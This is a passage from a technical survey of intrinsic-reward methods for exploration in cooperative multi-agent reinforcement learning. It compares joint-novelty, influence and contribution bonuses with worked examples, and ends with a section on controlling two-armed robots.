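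JIM found the best solution in 8 of 11 runs, plain QMIX in 2, and the version with local novelty in none. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be due to chance, but local novelty did not help.

In a box-pushing task, two agents in a continuous two-by-two-metre arena had to push an object onto a landmark for a reward of 100. Plain QMIX performed very poorly. JIM and the local version did about equally well, because one agent could push the object there by itself. The task required exploration, but exploring joint situations gave no added benefit.

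In the coordinated placement task, set in the same arena, the team received 10 per step if both agents stood on red landmarks, 2 if both stood on blue, 1 if both stood on yellow and 0.5 if only one agent stood on blue or yellow. Each agent could see only 60 cm around it. Plain QMIX nearly always ended on blue. The local version reached red in 2 of 11 runs and often ended with just one agent on a landmark. JIM reached red in more than half of its runs and otherwise ended with both agents on blue. JIM did significantly worse with only the lifelong or only the episodic term than with the full bonus.

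JIM also ran faster than the local version, since it trains one novelty module instead of one per agent. Ten million steps took 8.5 hours with JIM, 10.5 with local novelty and 6.5 with no bonus.

### Why joint counting did worse in the treasure hunt

Iqbal and Sha also tried rewarding joint novelty, using as the bonus the inverse count of how often the agents had occupied their current combination of positions. On all three tasks in the two-agent gridworld, agents learned less efficiently with this bonus than with Iqbal and Sha's selector.

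The most likely explanation is the kind of task. A treasure in the east room is worth the same wherever the other agent is. But a joint count treats "A in the east room, B in the north" and "A in the east room, B in the south" as different situations, so it rewards A for staying in the east room while B moves around. Even when both agents had to collect the same treasure, they did not have to do so at the same time. In rel_overgen and the placement task, the reward depends on the agents' joint situation. Box pushing only partly supports this explanation. JIM lost its advantage there, but it did no worse than local novelty.

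The two bonuses also differ in design. A plain count treats neighbouring joint positions as unrelated and has no episodic term, and JIM did much worse without its episodic term. Iqbal and Sha compared the joint count with a selector that could choose among five reward types, whereas JIM was compared with the same formula applied locally. Iqbal and Sha's experiment therefore does not show whether a joint count is worse than independent counts.

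Joint novelty has a more basic weakness, which Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025) analyse without any task reward in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*. They use three scores for how evenly a team spreads its visits, measured over joint situations, over each agent's own situations separately, or over one pool of all the agents' visits.

Two agents can earn a high joint score without going far. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and each agent shuffles back and forth along eight cells. Together they have 64 possible joint positions, enough for a different one at every step, so they could get the maximum joint score while leaving most of the map unexplored. Their pooled score would be low, because it is highest when the two agents cover different cells.

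In theory, the joint score is also the hardest to control from a few episodes. Zamboni and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's average coverage and its coverage in a limited number of episodes. The bound grows with the square root of the number of situations, so on the 40-position line it is about 6 times looser for the joint score than for the per-agent score with two agents, and about 250 times looser with four. For the pooled score, adding agents tightens the bound because each agent adds visits.

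They tested all three scores on a task with two rooms, a door and two switches, where one agent must stand on a switch for the other to pass. With 50-step episodes, agents trained on the joint score reached a high score without covering the space evenly, while agents trained on the pooled score divided the space between them. When the agents were then given a sparse reward for reaching a target, those pretrained on the pooled score learned faster, while pretraining on the per-agent score was harmful. With 150-step episodes, pretraining on the joint score did not substantially improve on starting from scratch. Each result comes from four runs, in a task where covering ground matters.

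In a more recent comparison, Son and colleagues (2026) used the same learner but calculated their time-distance bonus from each agent's own state, its full observation or the joint state. The agent's own state worked best. They attribute the joint version's weakness to the difficulty of estimating distances in many dimensions. The observation version suffered because teammates, who are also learning, keep changing what an agent sees. But most of their tasks reward progress at every step, for example by how much closer a package came to its goal. With that guidance, a team depends much less on the bonus to find the right combination, so the result is weak evidence about a task like rel_overgen.

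### Sharing a single number

Four later methods try to get some of the benefit of joint novelty without measuring the novelty of every combination. MACE, from *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024), does not use centralized training. Each agent learns by itself and, at each step, sends its teammates a single number for the novelty of its own observation. Every agent's bonus includes the sum of these numbers.

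If agent A stands in a familiar place while agent B enters a new room, a local novelty bonus gives A almost nothing. Giving each agent the sum of both bonuses lets A share B's. But the sum stays small when the agents reach a new combination of individually familiar states, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of the two robots has been at its own end of the bar 100 times, but never at the same time as the other. With a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of visits, the sum is 0.02, while a joint count would give 1 the first time they are there together.

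MACE adds a second bonus that rewards an agent for actions that lead its teammates to new places:

$$r^{i\to j} = z_j\,\log\frac{p(a_i\mid o_i, z_j)}{\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)} .$$

Here z_j is the total discounted novelty that teammate j collects from that step on, which can be computed only once the episode is over. The fraction is the probability of agent i's action given z_j, divided by its probability under i's policy. Suppose agent A stays on a switch 20 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the time in cases where B went on to collect a novelty of 5. Staying on the switch in those cases earns a bonus of 5 × ln 4 ≈ 6.9. If A's action were unrelated to B's discoveries, the fraction would be 1 and the bonus 0.

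The factor z_j gives an agent more credit for influencing a teammate when the teammate's novelty is higher. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two situations. Its choice mostly determines whether the teammate gets a novelty of 1 or 5 in the first situation, and 5 or 9 in the second. If both actions are equally likely, mutual information, the ordinary measure of dependence, is 0.31 nats in both situations, but weighting by z_j gives a score of 0.93 in the first and 2.17 in the second.

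The main tests used 30×30 gridworlds in which agents must hold switches to open doors for each other, and each receives a reward of 100 only when all are in the target room. Two agents have 810,000 joint positions. The base algorithm was independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO by itself. Agents with only local novelty solved none of the three maps. Adding the sum helped, and also adding the influence bonus gave the best results on all three. One likely reason is that the influence bonus was highest around the switch, which agents have to keep returning to after it loses its local novelty. Replacing the influence bonus with unweighted mutual information, or with z_j alone, made the results worse.

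In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, the sum contributed more than the influence bonus, and combining them again worked best. MACE also learned faster or won more often on three StarCraft combat maps with sparse rewards. These experiments compared MACE only with reduced versions of itself, so they show that both parts help, but not how much worse a team does without a joint measure.

### Novelty in a teammate's view

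*MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent when a teammate's observation becomes novel. If the blue agent opens a door and the red agent sees a new corridor, the blue agent gets a bonus. This *mutual intrinsic reward* uses the largest novelty among the teammates' observations and is added to the agent's own novelty bonus. A weighting step gives most of the mutual reward to agents whose own novelty is also high, so that agents do not neglect their own exploration.

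The method needs no extra networks because it reuses the agents' existing novelty modules. However, it cannot identify which agent caused the new observation. If the red agent walks into a new room by itself, the blue agent may also earn a reward.

Chen and colleagues added the mutual reward to two single-agent novelty methods, both running on MAPPO. NovelD rewards increases in random-network error, like JIM's lifelong term, and DEIR rewards observations that are far from earlier ones in the same episode. The 15 test maps were mazes of doors and switches for two or three agents. The team received a reward only when everyone reached the goal, from 1 for finishing at the deadline to nearly 2 for finishing at once. A selection of the scores:

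| Map | Agents | MAPPO | NovelD | NovelD + mutual | DEIR | DEIR + mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKeyB 6×6 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| DoorSwitch 8×8 | 2 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| DoorSwitchC 8×8 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| DoorSwitch 16×16 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| DoorSwitchC 16×16 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

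The mutual reward raised DEIR's score on 14 of the 15 maps. It raised NovelD's score on 10, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on four, all among the smaller maps. On the larger two-agent maps, the gain was often several-fold. On the three-agent maps of 12×12 and above, no method scored more than 0.11, so the mutual reward did not solve the problem of scale. The scores are the best average each method reached, with no measure of spread, so they probably overstate how well all the methods perform.

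Chen and colleagues warn that the mutual reward can hurt performance in hard tasks that need no collaboration. They also note that it has trouble rewarding joint actions that affect a teammate's observations only much later.

### Sharing experience instead of novelty

*Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) adapts Never Give Up, a single-agent method that combines episodic and lifelong novelty, but keeps only the episodic part. Each agent compares its new observation with its own earlier ones in the episode and earns a larger intrinsic reward the more they differ. The experiments used a pursuit game in which several agents chase one evader and all receive a reward when any of them catches it. Most settings had 15 runs of 200,000 steps.

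The bonus gave moderately higher returns than ordinary Q-learning and made learning steadier. Results were best when the pursuers all learned from one shared store of experience. The researchers also tried sharing novelty, so that a situation stopped being new for everyone once k different agents had visited it. With k = 1, which closely resembles Iqbal and Sha's minimum reward, agents improved faster at first, but agents with separate novelty later overtook them. Higher values of k gave worse results. Giving the agents different intrinsic weights (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4) worked no better than giving them all a weight of 0.1.

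A single pursuer can make the catch, so the game rewards coordination but does not require it. The result suggests that when agents have similar jobs, pooling their experience can be more useful than pooling their novelty. It provides no evidence on tasks where the reward depends on what the agents do in combination.

### Each agent's share of joint novelty

JIM gives every agent the same bonus, even an agent that did nothing to make the situation new. The counterfactual conditional likelihood reward of Aydeniz and colleagues keeps a joint memory but calculates a separate bonus for each agent, in four steps:

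1. A fixed random network compresses each agent's observation into four numbers, and the system joins these into one vector for the team.
2. The system makes a second version of the vector in which agent i's part is left as it was one step earlier.
3. For each version, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest team vector from earlier in the episode, and keeps the larger of the two distances as a common radius.
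4. Within that radius, it counts how many of agent i's own earlier observations lie near its current one (n_act) and near its previous one (n_cf).

The bonus depends on the difference between F(n_act + 1) and F(n_cf + 1), where F is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Aydeniz and colleagues define it so that an agent gains by moving to a more typical observation, but their training procedure reverses the sign:

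$$r_i = \log\big(1 + e^{\,F(n_{\text{cf}}+1) - F(n_{\text{act}}+1)}\big), \quad \text{capped at 5}.$$

An agent that moves from a spot with nine earlier neighbours to one with two receives a reward of 1.56, and the reverse move gives 0.23. An agent that stays where it is receives 0.69, because its two observations are identical. The formula therefore favours moving to rarer places, but it also keeps rewarding idle agents. Teammates affect the reward only through the radius, which is a weak link for a method meant to target combinations.

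In the main test, rovers had to observe a point of interest together. The hardest setting had one distant point, and teams of three to six rovers earned a reward only if every member was there. The counterfactual bonus was compared with a local bonus that rewards each rover for observations far from its own earlier ones. Over ten runs, the rovers with the local bonus failed, and their paths clustered in the same regions. Those with the counterfactual bonus learned to reach the point together and earned high rewards. With two points and teams of six to ten rovers, of which only three to five had to meet, the local bonus did moderately well and the counterfactual bonus did better. Combining the two bonuses sped up learning most where the local bonus already worked.

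In the rover tests, Aydeniz and colleagues also multiplied the bonus by a point's value whenever a rover came within range of that point. This gives the agents a hint about where the reward is, so the gain is not due to novelty alone. Without this hint, the method also beat the local bonus in three games where three agents faced an adversary. They expect the neighbour counts to become less accurate as teams grow, and they did not compare their reward with a plain joint bonus such as JIM.

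## Rewarding each agent for its influence or contribution

Novelty bonuses give an agent little reason to stay on a switch that holds a door open for its partner. Other bonuses reward an agent for what it changes, such as a teammate's choices or prospects, or an object the team has to move. Most compare what happened with a model's estimate of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

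### Changing what a teammate does

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agent k when its action changes the choice that another agent, j, makes. For one pair of agents, the reward is

$$c_k = \mathrm{KL}\Big[\,p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j\mid \tilde a_k,s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k\mid s_j)\Big].$$

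The first distribution is j's policy given k's action. The second is j's policy averaged over every action ã_k that k might have taken, weighted by each action's probability. With more than two agents, k's reward is the sum over all the others.

Suppose j cannot see whether there are apples beyond its field of view, but it can see k, which walks only when it is heading for an apple. Agent k walks on 20 per cent of steps. When k walks, j goes the same way with probability 0.9, and when k stands still, it does so with probability 0.15. The average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, so walking earns k

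$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79,$$

while standing still earns it 0.06. Averaged over k's own behaviour, the reward is 0.21 nats, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

Computing the reward requires knowing how j would have responded to actions that k did not take. The basic version gets this from j's policy network during centralized training, and it lets k influence only agents that do not earn the bonus themselves. In a later version, each agent trains its own network to predict the others' actions, so it needs no access to their policies.

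The test games, Cleanup and Harvest, are social dilemmas. Each agent earns its own reward for collecting apples, and all of them do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted not to. In both games, agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more in total than either ordinary agents or agents that could see each other's actions but had no bonus. In Harvest, only the influence reward led to any reasonable learning. Jaques and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps. In one Cleanup run, the signalling described in the apple example emerged without any instruction. The influencer walked only when pursuing an apple, and its teammates learned to read its movements.

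These results do not show that influence is always helpful, and Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. The reward does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. If j turns back with probability 0.9 when k blocks a corridor and 0.15 when k does not, k still receives a reward of 0.79 for blocking.

The reward is also higher for rare actions than for reliable ones. If k gives its signal on 95 per cent of steps rather than 20 per cent, j's average policy is almost the same as its response to the signal. Giving the signal then earns 0.006, and failing to give it earns 1.29.

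Agents can become predictable to each other without being useful. If k steps left or right at random and j copies it, k earns a bonus of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step, the most possible with two equally likely actions, but the pair achieves nothing. In the basic version, j has no reason to copy, because it learns only from its own extrinsic reward. If the whole team shared the bonus, j would have a reason to copy.

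Jaques and colleagues avoid these problems with a message channel. At each step, an agent sends a symbol that the others receive at the next step, and it earns the influence reward only for how much the symbol changes their actions. The listeners choose their actions using a policy trained on extrinsic reward alone, so they should learn to ignore messages that don't help them. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no extrinsic reward. However, listeners can learn which messages are helpful only from extrinsic rewards, so this safeguard doesn't work before a sparse-reward team has its first success.

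### Opening a door for a teammate

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, measure the effect on a teammate's next state instead of its next action. Their first reward, EITI, gives agent 1

$$\log\frac{p(s_2'\mid s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2)}{p(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of agent 2's next state given both agents' states and actions, and the denominator is its probability given only agent 2's state and action. If agent 1 has no effect on agent 2's next state, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

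Their second reward, EDTI, also takes into account what the change is worth to agent 2:

$$u_2 + \gamma\left(1-\frac{p(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)}{p(s_2'\mid s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2)}\right)V_2(s').$$

u₂ is agent 2's own curiosity bonus, and V₂ is the value to agent 2 of the resulting situation, counting both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Both methods need two learned models of agent 2's movements, one with agent 1 as an input and one without, and EDTI also needs V₂. Each agent also earns its own curiosity bonus, so the team keeps exploring where the agents do not interact.

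Suppose agent 2 tries to walk through a door that opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch. The room beyond is worth 10 to agent 2 unless it is empty, and staying outside is worth 4. The table shows both rewards for agent 1, ignoring u₂ and discounting.

| How often agent 1 holds the switch | What happens now | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of attempts | Agent 1 holds it, agent 2 enters | 3.0 | 9.5 |
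| 5% of attempts | The same, but the room is worth nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
| 95% of attempts | Agent 1 holds it, agent 2 enters | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 95% of attempts | Agent 1 steps off, agent 2 stays outside | 3.0 | 3.8 |

EITI rewards agent 1 equally for opening a useful door and a useless one, while EDTI removes the reward for the useless door. However, both formulas can reward agent 1 for shutting a reliable partner out. EDTI multiplies agent 1's influence by the value of the place where agent 2 ended up, without subtracting the value of the better place agent 2 missed. This incentive weakens if the task reward the team loses when the door shuts outweighs the bonus.

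Wang and colleagues tested the door case in Pass, a 30×30 maze with two rooms. One agent must hold a switch while the other goes through the door, and the second agent must then hold another switch for the first. The team earns a reward only when both have crossed. EITI identified the switches and the door within 100 training updates and EDTI within 2,100, and both learned the task much more efficiently than the baselines. A centralized policy with a curiosity bonus for the combined state also learned it, but extrinsic rewards began to dominate its behaviour only after about 7,000 updates. Agents trained with the social influence reward plus curiosity had not learned the task after 9,000 updates.

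In a second maze, three doors led to side rooms and only one room gave a reward. After 7,400 updates, agents with EITI still treated the three doors equally. Agents with EDTI had singled out the two combinations of switch and door that mattered, and they learned faster.

The most demanding test for coordination was Push-Box, in which a box moves only when two agents push it in the same direction at the same time. An agent that pushes alone stays where it is, but if its partner pushes too, it moves forward with the box. The partner has therefore changed the agent's next state and earns the bonus. All the baselines struggled to earn any reward, while EITI and EDTI were considerably more successful. Each curve came from five runs. Like the synergy bonus, the EITI and EDTI rewards depend on the joint push itself, but they are computed from the agents' movement and need no solo training.

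*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also rewards an agent for its effect on its teammates' next states, summed over all teammates. According to the paper, this lets one agent take control of others, which again leaves open whether the control is useful.

### Influence mixed with curiosity or a teammate's reward

Influence rewards give no guidance until agents start to affect each other, while novelty bonuses lead agents to places where they can't interact. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces COIN, which combines an influence reward with a curiosity reward. The influence reward measures how much agent i's action helps predict teammate k's next observation. Computing it requires one network that predicts this observation from k's history and action, and another that also takes i's action as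 input. The curiosity reward is the error in predicting all the agents' observations and the global state.

COIN adds the curiosity reward to the extrinsic reward as usual, but subtracts each agent's influence reward from that agent's value before the values enter the mixing network. Training fits the mixed total to the observed return, so the values before subtraction must rise to compensate. Agents choose actions by these higher values, so they favor influential actions more.

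In a football task with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, adding either an influence reward or a curiosity reward alone to QMIX lowered the average score by nearly 0.5. Adding both produced a score almost 0.2 higher than any other method tested. According to Li, Kuang and colleagues, influence alone failed because agents concentrated on affecting each other and neglected useful moves such as running to draw a defender away. On one StarCraft map, influence helped and curiosity did harm, because the winning plan was for one unit to lure several enemies into a corner and die there. On another, both helped, but curiosity helped more.

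The results also depended on the backbone. In Hallway, where agents in the same group must reach a goal at the same moment, adding COIN to QPLEX improved the average win rate by 60 per cent, but no exploration method helped QMIX much. In Aloha, ten agents share a network, and the penalty for a collision cancels the reward from 100 successful transmissions. Every method's performance improved at first and then dropped as the agents became cautious. COIN did not prevent the drop, though it still averaged nearly 20 more transmissions than its backbones. Influence rewards therefore do not remove the penalties that make agents avoid coordinated actions.

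*PIMAEX*, by Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), rewards an agent partly according to what happens to the teammate it influenced. The reward for agent j is

$$r_j=\sum_{k\ne j}\big[w_1\,\mathrm{PI}_{j\to k}+w_2\,\mathrm{PI}_{j\to k}\,r_k+w_3\,\mathrm{VI}_{j\to k}\big].$$

PI is the social influence measure of Jaques and colleagues, r_k is teammate k's own reward including a novelty bonus, and VI is how much j's message raises k's estimate of its future reward. The middle term, which is new, makes j's reward depend on whether its influence turned out well for k, so j gains nothing from changing the behaviour of a teammate that then earns nothing. As in the earlier message experiments, agents influence each other only by sending symbols. The system computes the counterfactuals by replacing each message with every other possible one, so it needs no model of the environment.

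Four agents played a game in which consuming an item earns 1 immediately, while exploring earns nothing but eventually raises production for everyone. Two agents had to explore at the same time to be certain of success. Kölle and colleagues tested each term of the PIMAEX reward separately. Plain PPO got worse as training went on, PPO with a novelty bonus did better, and all three PIMAEX variants did better still. The variant using the middle term produced the highest team return and the steadiest results.

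The differences in exploration were much smaller than the differences in return. Kölle and colleagues conclude that PIMAEX agents explored only slightly better than agents with the novelty bonus alone. The agents that explored most had only the first term, so sharing a teammate's novelty did not increase exploration. No method got more than two agents to explore at the same time. The experiment covered one small task with three seeds, and the reward was deceptive instead of sparse, so it provides little evidence about tasks in which no agent receives any reward before the first joint success.

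### Lazy agents

An agent's influence on things outside the team can also be measured, which allows detection of agents that contribute nothing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field's challenges, describes how such *lazy agents* arise. When one agent learns a useful policy, its partner's exploration can spoil the result, so the partner learns to do nothing. A shared reward encourages this because an idle agent receives as much as a busy one.

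*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) defines a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on *external states*, the parts of the environment outside the team, such as enemy units or a ball. Its method, LAIES, learns to predict the next external state and uses its predictions to estimate what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. It gives one bonus for an agent's individual effect and another for the team's collective effect. At the time, LAIES achieved the best results on several tasks, including sparse-reward versions of StarCraft and football.

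If the external state is the bar, a robot that wanders off has no effect on it and earns nothing, but one that knocks the bar off the table has a large effect and earns a large bonus. The bonus rewards agents for changing the external state, whether or not the change is useful. The designer also has to choose which parts of the state count as external, and if the choice is too broad, agents can earn the bonus from irrelevant changes.

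*Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalizes lazy agents by checking whether their observations are causally related to the team's reward. This check connects effort directly to the task but provides no signal while every reward is zero. LAIES measures changes in the environment, so it can detect idleness before the first success.

### Getting agents to push the same box

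Agents can all be busy without helping each other. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) illustrates this with Push-2-Box, in which two agents must push either of two boxes to a wall. A box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two cells when both do, and a lone agent is too slow to finish before the episode ends.

Their method, FIM, calculates a separate influence for each number d in the state description, such as a box's horizontal position:

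$$\mathrm{Inf}_d=\sum_i\Big(\big|\hat s'_d(s,\mathbf a)-s_d\big|-\mathbb E_{\tilde a_i}\big|\hat s'_d(s,\tilde a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})-s_d\big|\Big).$$

The learned forward model ŝ′ predicts how much d changes under the agents' actual actions, and how much it would change on average if agent i acted at random instead. The difference, summed over the agents, is the team's influence on d.

Pushing separate boxes scores as well on this measure as pushing one box together. Suppose that only one of an agent's eight moves pushes the box in the right direction. When both agents push the same box, it moves two cells, and replacing either agent with a random one would reduce this to 1.125 cells on average. Each agent's influence is therefore 0.875, for a total of 1.75. When they push one box each, each agent's influence is again 0.875, so the total is the same.

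To favour joint effort, FIM keeps a running total for each d, called an *eligibility trace*, and multiplies the current influence by it:

$$r^{\text{int}}=\sum_d w_d\,\mathrm{Inf}_d\,\max(e_d,1),\qquad e_d\leftarrow\gamma e_d+\mathrm{Inf}_d .$$

The table shows the result with γ = 0.99 and every weight w_d set to 1.

| What the agents do | Reward at the first step | Reward after ten such steps |
|---|---|---|
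| Both push the same box | 1.75 | 29.3 |
| Each pushes its own box | 1.75 | 14.6 |
| One pushes, the other wanders | 0.875 | 7.3 |
| They push one box from opposite sides, and it stays still | −1.75 | −1.75 |

Two agents that stay on the same box eventually earn twice as much as two that work apart. Opposed pushes receive a negative reward because the box would have moved if either agent had acted at random. The comparison uses random actions rather than the agents' current policies, so a reliable team keeps the reward it would lose under social influence or EITI.

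The weights w_d determine how much FIM focuses on each part d of the state. FIM gives more weight to parts whose changes have low entropy, such as those that rarely change under the current policies. In one football task, the opposing goalkeeper's position had an entropy of 0.27 and an attacker's position 0.73. With the method's softmax temperature of 0.1, this difference would give the goalkeeper's position about 100 times the weight of the attacker's. In a recorded attack, the agents slowly drew the goalkeeper out of position and then scored.

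Only the full version of FIM solved Push-2-Box. The trace alone failed because the agents spread their influence over all parts of the state, and the weights alone failed because the agents did not stay on one box. QMIX and LAIES also failed, although LAIES was already targeting the boxes' positions. FIM also had the highest success rates on the StarCraft and football tasks, each with five seeds. In Overcooked, it raised the score of independent PPO from 195.7 to 218.5. Park and colleagues tuned FIM's settings through ablations and ran the competing methods from their published code, so part of FIM's lead may come from tuning.

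The weights direct agents towards whatever is hard to change, which may not be what the task requires. A heavy cupboard in the corner of the Push-2-Box room would attract as much attention as the boxes. In the StarCraft tests, the weight on the agents' own health rose during training because they were avoiding fights. Park and colleagues say the higher weight encouraged the agents to attack, but the formula measures the size of a change, not its direction, so losing health can also earn a reward. The bonus also grows with persistence and can overwhelm the extrinsic reward. Training became unstable when the intrinsic weight was too large.

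### Learning a reward for each agent

*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) learns a parameterized reward function for each agent instead of defining the agent's contribution by formula. The algorithm, which needs no model of the environment, alternates between training the agents' policies and their reward functions. Each agent's policy learns from its own proxy critic, which estimates the return from the extrinsic reward plus that agent's weighted learned reward. The algorithm then adjusts the reward functions' parameters to increase the extrinsic reward the team earns with the resulting policies. If rewarding one unit for retreating leads to more victories, its learned reward for retreating rises.

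LIIR, published at NeurIPS 2019, outperformed several leading methods in StarCraft II battles and gave different agents different rewards at the same step. One NeurIPS reviewer called it a straightforward extension of an existing single-agent method.

Tying the learned reward to the team's return guards against rewarding useless influence, but it also limits LIIR when rewards are sparse. If every episode earns zero, the reward function's parameters receive no useful signal because no change to them improves the return. LIIR therefore can't lead a team to its first success, though it can divide the credit once the team has some successes.

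Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use prior knowledge to fill this gap. They extract rules from recorded games with decision trees and turn them into preferences over actions. One rule for a small StarCraft battle tells a unit to move when its health is below 15 or when it cannot attack. The intrinsic reward is the negative distance between the agent's action preferences and the rule's:

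$$r_i^{\text{int}}=-\lVert \phi(\mathcal H(o_i))-\phi(A_i)\rVert_2 ,$$

where 𝓗(o_i) gives the rule's preferences for the agent's observation, A_i gives the agent's own, and φ converts both into a comparable form. If the rule favours moving over attacking by 0.8 to 0.2, and the agent prefers attacking by 0.7 to 0.3, the reward is −0.71 when φ leaves the numbers unchanged. The average over the agents is added to the team's reward, and each agent also learns from its own reward directly.

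The method, called LIGHT, outperformed LIIR, QMIX and three other algorithms in StarCraft and in a game where agents gather food together. The StarCraft setting described as sparse gave agents 10 for each enemy killed, −5 for each ally lost and 200 for winning, which is much more guidance than a single reward at the end.

LIGHT measures how well an agent's behavior agrees with the rules, not its influence or contribution. An agent can match the rules perfectly without affecting anything, and rules from games in which no robots lifted the bar together would penalize the first robots to try lifting it together.

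### Contributions that only guide exploration

In *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reward each agent for its own effect on the whole environment. Their method, ICES, measures agent i's contribution as

$$r_i^{\text{int}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(z'\mid s,\mathbf a)\ \big\|\ p(z'\mid s,\mathbf a_{-i})\,\big],$$

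where z′ is a compressed description of the next state and **a**₋ᵢ is the action of everyone except agent i. It needs a model that predicts z′ with agent i's action and one that predicts it without. The two share a decoder, the network that reconstructs the full state, so that their descriptions are comparable. Random events in the environment make both predictions uncertain, which should prevent them from counting as a contribution.

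In the bar task, suppose each robot pulls on 10 per cent of steps. When both pull and the bar rises, the model that ignores robot 1's action gives the rise a probability of 0.1, so robot 1 receives a reward of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and so does robot 2. A robot that pulls alone receives no reward, because the bar would have stayed down whatever it did. The measure therefore rewards both robots for the joint lift without any solo training.

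The problem with reliable behaviour returns once the robots pull on 90 per cent of steps. Pulling together then earns each robot 0.11, but a robot that rests while its partner pulls earns 2.3. ICES reduces this problem by using the contributions only to train a separate exploration policy, which picks a small share of the actions during training and is then discarded. The agents' final policy learns from extrinsic reward alone.

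In the football task with three attackers, ICES won more than 60 per cent of games when it rewarded each agent for its own contribution. It won 40 per cent when every agent received the same reward for the team's collective effect, probably because players far from the ball were rewarded for what the player with the ball had done. Adding the individual contributions to the team's reward, as is usual with bonuses, gave even worse results.

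The exploration policy also sees the full state, which the agents lack when they act. Without it, the win rate on one StarCraft map fell from 60 to 20 per cent. The football results are averaged over eight runs and the StarCraft results over five, and the shaded ranges on the learning curves show only 50 per cent confidence intervals, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

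ICES looks only one step ahead, a limitation that Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Like the synergy bonus, it gives a robot almost no reward for grasping the bar. But its exploration policy maximizes the immediate contribution rather than a return, so it never passes the value of the lift back to the grasp. The extrinsic reward has to do this after exploration has produced a lift.

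## Two-armed robots

The two arms of one robot form a team in the sense used so far, because many tasks reward only what both arms do together. Unlike with two separate robots, a single computer can read both arms' sensors and command both arms.

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for robots with multi-fingered hands, lists four things that change when a robot has a second hand. The hands can take different roles, such as holding and turning. Two hands on one object form a closed chain, so a push from one hand reaches the other through the object. The arms can hit each other, and in one remote-control system, adding a collision check raised the time for each motion calculation from 0.74 to 7.85 milliseconds. The number of commands also doubles.

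Timing also becomes stricter. In a handover, the giving hand must let go only after the receiving hand has a grip. If the controller sends 20 commands a second and the giving hand lets go four steps (0.2 seconds) too early, the object falls about 20 cm in that time.

A single controller for both arms solves the problem of missing information, but if it explores by adding independent random noise to each joint, it is no more likely than two controllers to try the right pair of movements by accident. Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) point out in *EigenDEXplore* that learners commonly explore this way.

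### One controller or two

Some researchers model the two arms as one agent, with a single policy that receives the full state and outputs commands for both, as in the synergy-bonus experiments. Others model each arm as an agent with its own policy. Direct comparisons of the two approaches have produced conflicting results.

Abuelsamen reports that on Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of 20 tasks for two simulated hands, single-agent PPO beat multi-agent algorithms on most tasks. The benchmark's designers attribute this to PPO's access to every observation, while the multi-agent learners had only some of them. Another method, AsymDex, also uses one controller but halves the number of commands. It fully controls the fingers and wrist of one hand, while the other hand only moves and turns its object.

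*DexDuet* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Each hand has its own policy, but both policies share one neural network. Each policy receives its own hand's state, the object's state, and the partner's pose, joint movements and previous action. The critic receives everything, including contact forces. The researchers scored how closely an object followed a demonstrated path, from 0 to 100, and how steadily each robot hand held the part that the human's hand had held. The per-hand design scored 89.7 for tracking and 80.5 for contact, compared with 74.1 and 62.1 for a single policy controlling both hands. The single policy tracked less precisely in 20 of 21 paired runs.

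Sharing a network lets what one hand learns help the other. The per-hand design also changes how PPO limits its updates. PPO compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. If a good action has already become more than 1.2 times as likely, PPO stops learning from that sample. For a single policy, the ratio covers both hands and is the product of their separate ratios:

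$$\rho = \rho_L\,\rho_R .$$

If each hand's action has become 1.15 times as likely, the product is 1.32, which exceeds the limit, so the sample stops training both hands even though neither has passed the limit on its own. DexDuet avoids this by applying the limit to each hand separately. The comparison tested the per-hand design as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separate limits and how much from the shared network.

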